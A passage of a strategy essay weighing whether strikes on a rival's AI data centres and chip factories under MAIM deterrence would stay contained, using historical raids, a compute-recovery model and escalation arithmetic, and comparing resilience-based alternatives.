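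The fear also restrains a government only if it thinks that holding back will keep it safe. American assurances let Iran believe this in June 2025, but Iran no longer believed it in 2026, after the attackers had killed its leader. An attacker that bombs a rival's AI project and continues its own is asking the rival to accept permanent inferiority. Delaney thinks that China would probably provoke escalation if it sabotaged American AI while racing ahead itself. But he expects that if China were worried enough to attack, it would be willing to limit its own AI work in exchange for an American slowdown. That offer would reassure the United States much as the American assurances reassured Iran.

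AI could also make the fear less stabilising. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes worries that advanced AI could find a rival's missile submarines or build a missile defence with no gaps. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence designed them. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified fears could make states quick to attack in a crisis. A government that has just lost its data centres, and thinks its nuclear forces may soon be useless too, has less reason to wait.

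Of the five reasons, the target's inability to retaliate and its involvement in another war mostly do not apply. Deniability applies mainly to sabotage short of bombing, and announced retaliation applies mainly when losses are small. Fear of a larger attack applies strongly, but it restrains the target most when the attacker can show that it has no further aims.

### What agreed exposure would change

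MAIM's supporters could reply that an agreement would create new reasons for restraint. If both countries built their largest data centres in remote places and left them exposed, an attack might kill only a few night-shift technicians. That would matter a good deal, because low death tolls made it easier for Iraq not to retaliate in 1981 and for the United States not to retaliate after the Al Udeid attack.

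Agreed limits would also make an attack easier to interpret. Suppose both governments had declared that they would not let AI systems run their own research without inspection. A state that broke the rule would know why it had been attacked, and the attacker could promise to stop once inspectors returned. Israel had no such understanding with Iraq in 1981 or Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Iran had to infer America's intentions from statements and aircraft movements.

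The drawback is that a declared data centre, unlike Al Kibar, would not be secret. It would appear on maps in both capitals. Its destruction would be public within the hour, and the government that owned it would have to explain why it had left such a valuable site undefended.

Assad had broken his commitments to the IAEA, and retaliation would have drawn attention to that. A government that had broken an AI agreement might likewise prefer to say little, but it would probably dispute the charge. AI research has no equivalent of the graphite and uranium that inspectors found in Syria, so the two sides could argue for months about whether a training run had broken the agreement.

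Inspections create another difficulty, because an attacker could use the list of declared sites to choose targets. Iran had a military reason to keep inspectors away from its damaged plants after June 2025, and the United States and China would have a similar reason to be vague about which data centres mattered most. Governments would also find it harder to leave data centres exposed as AI became more valuable. Modern War Institute warns that if a few dozen huge sites come to support much of the economy, defence planners will have to consider protecting them from sabotage and missiles. Each protective step would weaken the agreement, even if the government meant only to guard against terrorists.

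Agreed exposure would therefore help most with accidental escalation, in which one side misreads a limited attack as the start of a larger one. It would help much less if the struck government understood that the attack was limited but found the loss unacceptable.

### How little three cases prove

Someone writing in late 2025 could have counted the strikes on Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025 as contained, but three cases are weak evidence that such strikes stay contained. If each strike independently has a probability p of causing a wider war, the chance that none of the three does so is (1 − p)³, which falls to 5% when p is about 63%. Three contained strikes are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true escalation rate of up to about 63%.

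The 63% figure is an upper limit, not an estimate of the risk. Three cases alone cannot rule out a risk that high. An analyst may have other reasons to think the risk is lower, such as the weakness of the struck state, but the conclusion then depends on those reasons and not on the three cases. Bringing the upper limit below 10% by counting cases alone would take 29 contained strikes in a row.

Only two of the three cases still count as contained, because a larger war followed the June 2025 strikes within nine months. One escalation in three cases raises the upper limit on the escalation rate to about 86%. The result depends heavily on the period chosen, which is a reason to distrust it in so small a sample.

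Treating the three attacks as independent also overstates the evidence they provide, because Israel took part in all of them and planned the later ones with the earlier ones in mind. The selection effect makes such strikes look even safer. None of the three targets had nuclear weapons, so the sample contains no preventive strikes by one nuclear-armed great power on another's territory.

### Why one strike may not be enough

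Israel destroyed Osirak and Al Kibar in one raid each, so Iraq and Syria each had to decide only once whether to respond. AI compute is spread over many sites, and companies are adding to it quickly. An attacker that wanted to stop a project, rather than interrupt it, might need repeated raids on many sites.

A quantitative model published in 2026 estimates how much attacks on American and Chinese compute would delay each country in reaching superintelligence. It starts with a forecast of each country's computing power and of improvements in AI software, then removes some of the computing power and calculates the delay. The main variables are the share of compute destroyed, whether the attacker also hits the factories that make AI chips, and whether the attacks continue.

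Destroying only the largest data centres causes little delay in this model. Even if an attacker destroys 90% of a country's compute, new chips soon replace most of it. Attacking chip factories early works much better, and the longest delay it causes is nearly ten times as long. Only a few plants make and package the most advanced chips. But by the time AI looks dangerous enough to justify an attack, the rival may already have installed most of the chips it needs.

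Combining the two kinds of attack keeps them effective for longer. The most extreme version, which also destroys 90% of new compute every month, causes the longest delays. Even so, no attack in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of more than three years. Over a wider range of conditions, the model suggests a delay of roughly one to five years.

The attacker would have to hit several dozen targets, some made up of several buildings or power connections. Mazarr mentions hundreds, though he may be counting a broader range of AI-related sites. Either number is far larger than in Syria, where Israel bombed a single reactor. The most useful factories to hit include those of the Taiwanese company TSMC, so an effective campaign could also bring Taiwan into the conflict.

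The struck government could recover faster by taking control of the compute that survived. If it gave 90% of that compute to its leading AI company, all for research, this would cancel most of the delay from a combined attack on data centres and factories. A blockade of Taiwan might even backfire by frightening Washington into concentrating its compute. The company's AI project would then probably come under government protection, and a second attack on it would look much more like an attack on the state.

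These results depend on uncertain forecasts, including that AI will greatly speed up its own development. The model also assumes that the struck country keeps building at its planned pace, although an attack would scare off private investors. It covers only the destruction of compute, so cyberattacks or economic pressure might achieve more. But the basic problem that destroyed compute can be replaced does not depend on these details.

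As a simplified example, suppose a rival's stock of compute doubles every nine months and a strike destroys 90% of it, while new chips keep arriving as planned. If the original stock is 1, the strike leaves 0.1, and new chips add 2^(t/9) − 1 after t months. The rival is back to its original stock when 0.1 + 2^(t/9) − 1 = 1, which takes about eight months.

When the rival had regained its pre-attack stock of compute, it would still have only about half of what it would have had without the attack. But its delay would shrink over time. After 18 months, its stock would be 3.1 times the pre-attack level instead of 4 times, which would put it only about three months behind. These estimates depend heavily on the supply of new chips. If the attack also cut purchases by 90%, and they then grew at the old rate, the rival would need about 30 months to regain its pre-attack stock.

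An attacker could try to keep the rival's compute low by destroying 90% of it each time it recovered. The table assumes that new chips keep arriving as planned and that each strike carries an independent 10% risk of a wider war.

| Strike | Months after the first strike | Chance that a wider war has begun |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 10% |
| Second | 8 | 19% |
| Third | 13 | 27% |
| Fourth | 17 | 34% |
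| Fifth | 20 | 41% |

The intervals shorten because the rival adds more chips each month than the month before. Five strikes would keep the rival at or below its original level for only about 22 months, and the risk of a wider war, which looks tolerable for one strike, would rise to 41% over all five.

The true risk would probably change from one strike to the next. It could fall if the attacks destroyed the rival's means of retaliation, but that is unlikely against a nuclear power. Iran's experience suggests the risk could also rise, since Iran responded much more widely to the second American attack than to the first. If the risk began at 10% and grew by five percentage points with each strike, the cumulative risk after five strikes would be 68%.

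An attack that would delay the rival for longer is therefore harder to keep contained. A small attack on one or two data centres is easier to present as limited and to follow with an offer of talks, but the rival can soon replace what it lost. An attack large enough to delay the rival by several years would hit dozens of sites in the homeland of a nuclear power, which could easily mistake it for the start of a general war.

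Hendrycks and Khoja, who support MAIM, reasonably answer that threats can be useful even if they do not stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection, and might choose less dangerous research methods. A delay of a few months could also help a great deal if the two governments used it to negotiate. But then the strike would be valuable mainly for the agreement it led to, and the attacker would need the rival to respond to an attack on its homeland by negotiating.

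### Resilience instead of threats

Some of MAIM's critics would rather make such attacks pointless. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The proposal draws on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It aims to get the United States through the transition to AGI without a disaster, whatever course AI takes, and with as many options left as possible. It does not aim to win the race or slow it down.

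In Mazarr's more detailed version, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Washington would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. It would disperse, conceal, harden and defend its data centres, and prepare society for cyberattacks and other harm from AI. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

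Data centers could be made much more physically resilient. After Iran's attacks in the Gulf, Bloomberg analyst Michael Deng said that people had long taken physical resilience for granted, according to Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026).

Resilient compute could help keep strikes contained, because attackers would have less reason to strike if they expected to gain little, and a government that could recover quickly would have less reason to treat a strike as a catastrophe.

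But resilience also removes the exposure that MAIM depends on. Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably warn that a secretive, heavily protected race would invite panic. If the United States spread its compute across hidden sites, China would find it harder to tell whether an American project was dangerous and would need a larger operation to attack it. Resilience might therefore make strikes rarer but more violent.

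The period before the protection is complete could be the most dangerous. Israel attacked Osirak and Al Kibar shortly before they were due to start running, because it expected a later attack to be much harder to justify. China might decide to attack for a similar reason if it saw the United States moving its most important AI work underground. The United States could reduce this risk by starting the protection early, while neither side thinks superintelligence is close, and by dispersing ordinary commercial data centres as well as the most advanced ones.

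Mazarr argues for resilience largely because he expects AI to advance unevenly and in many small steps, so that no single moment gives one country complete dominance. He accepts that a sudden threshold could change the calculation. If leaders believed a rival would pass one within months, a promise not to attack might mean little to them, and they would have less time to check whether they were right.
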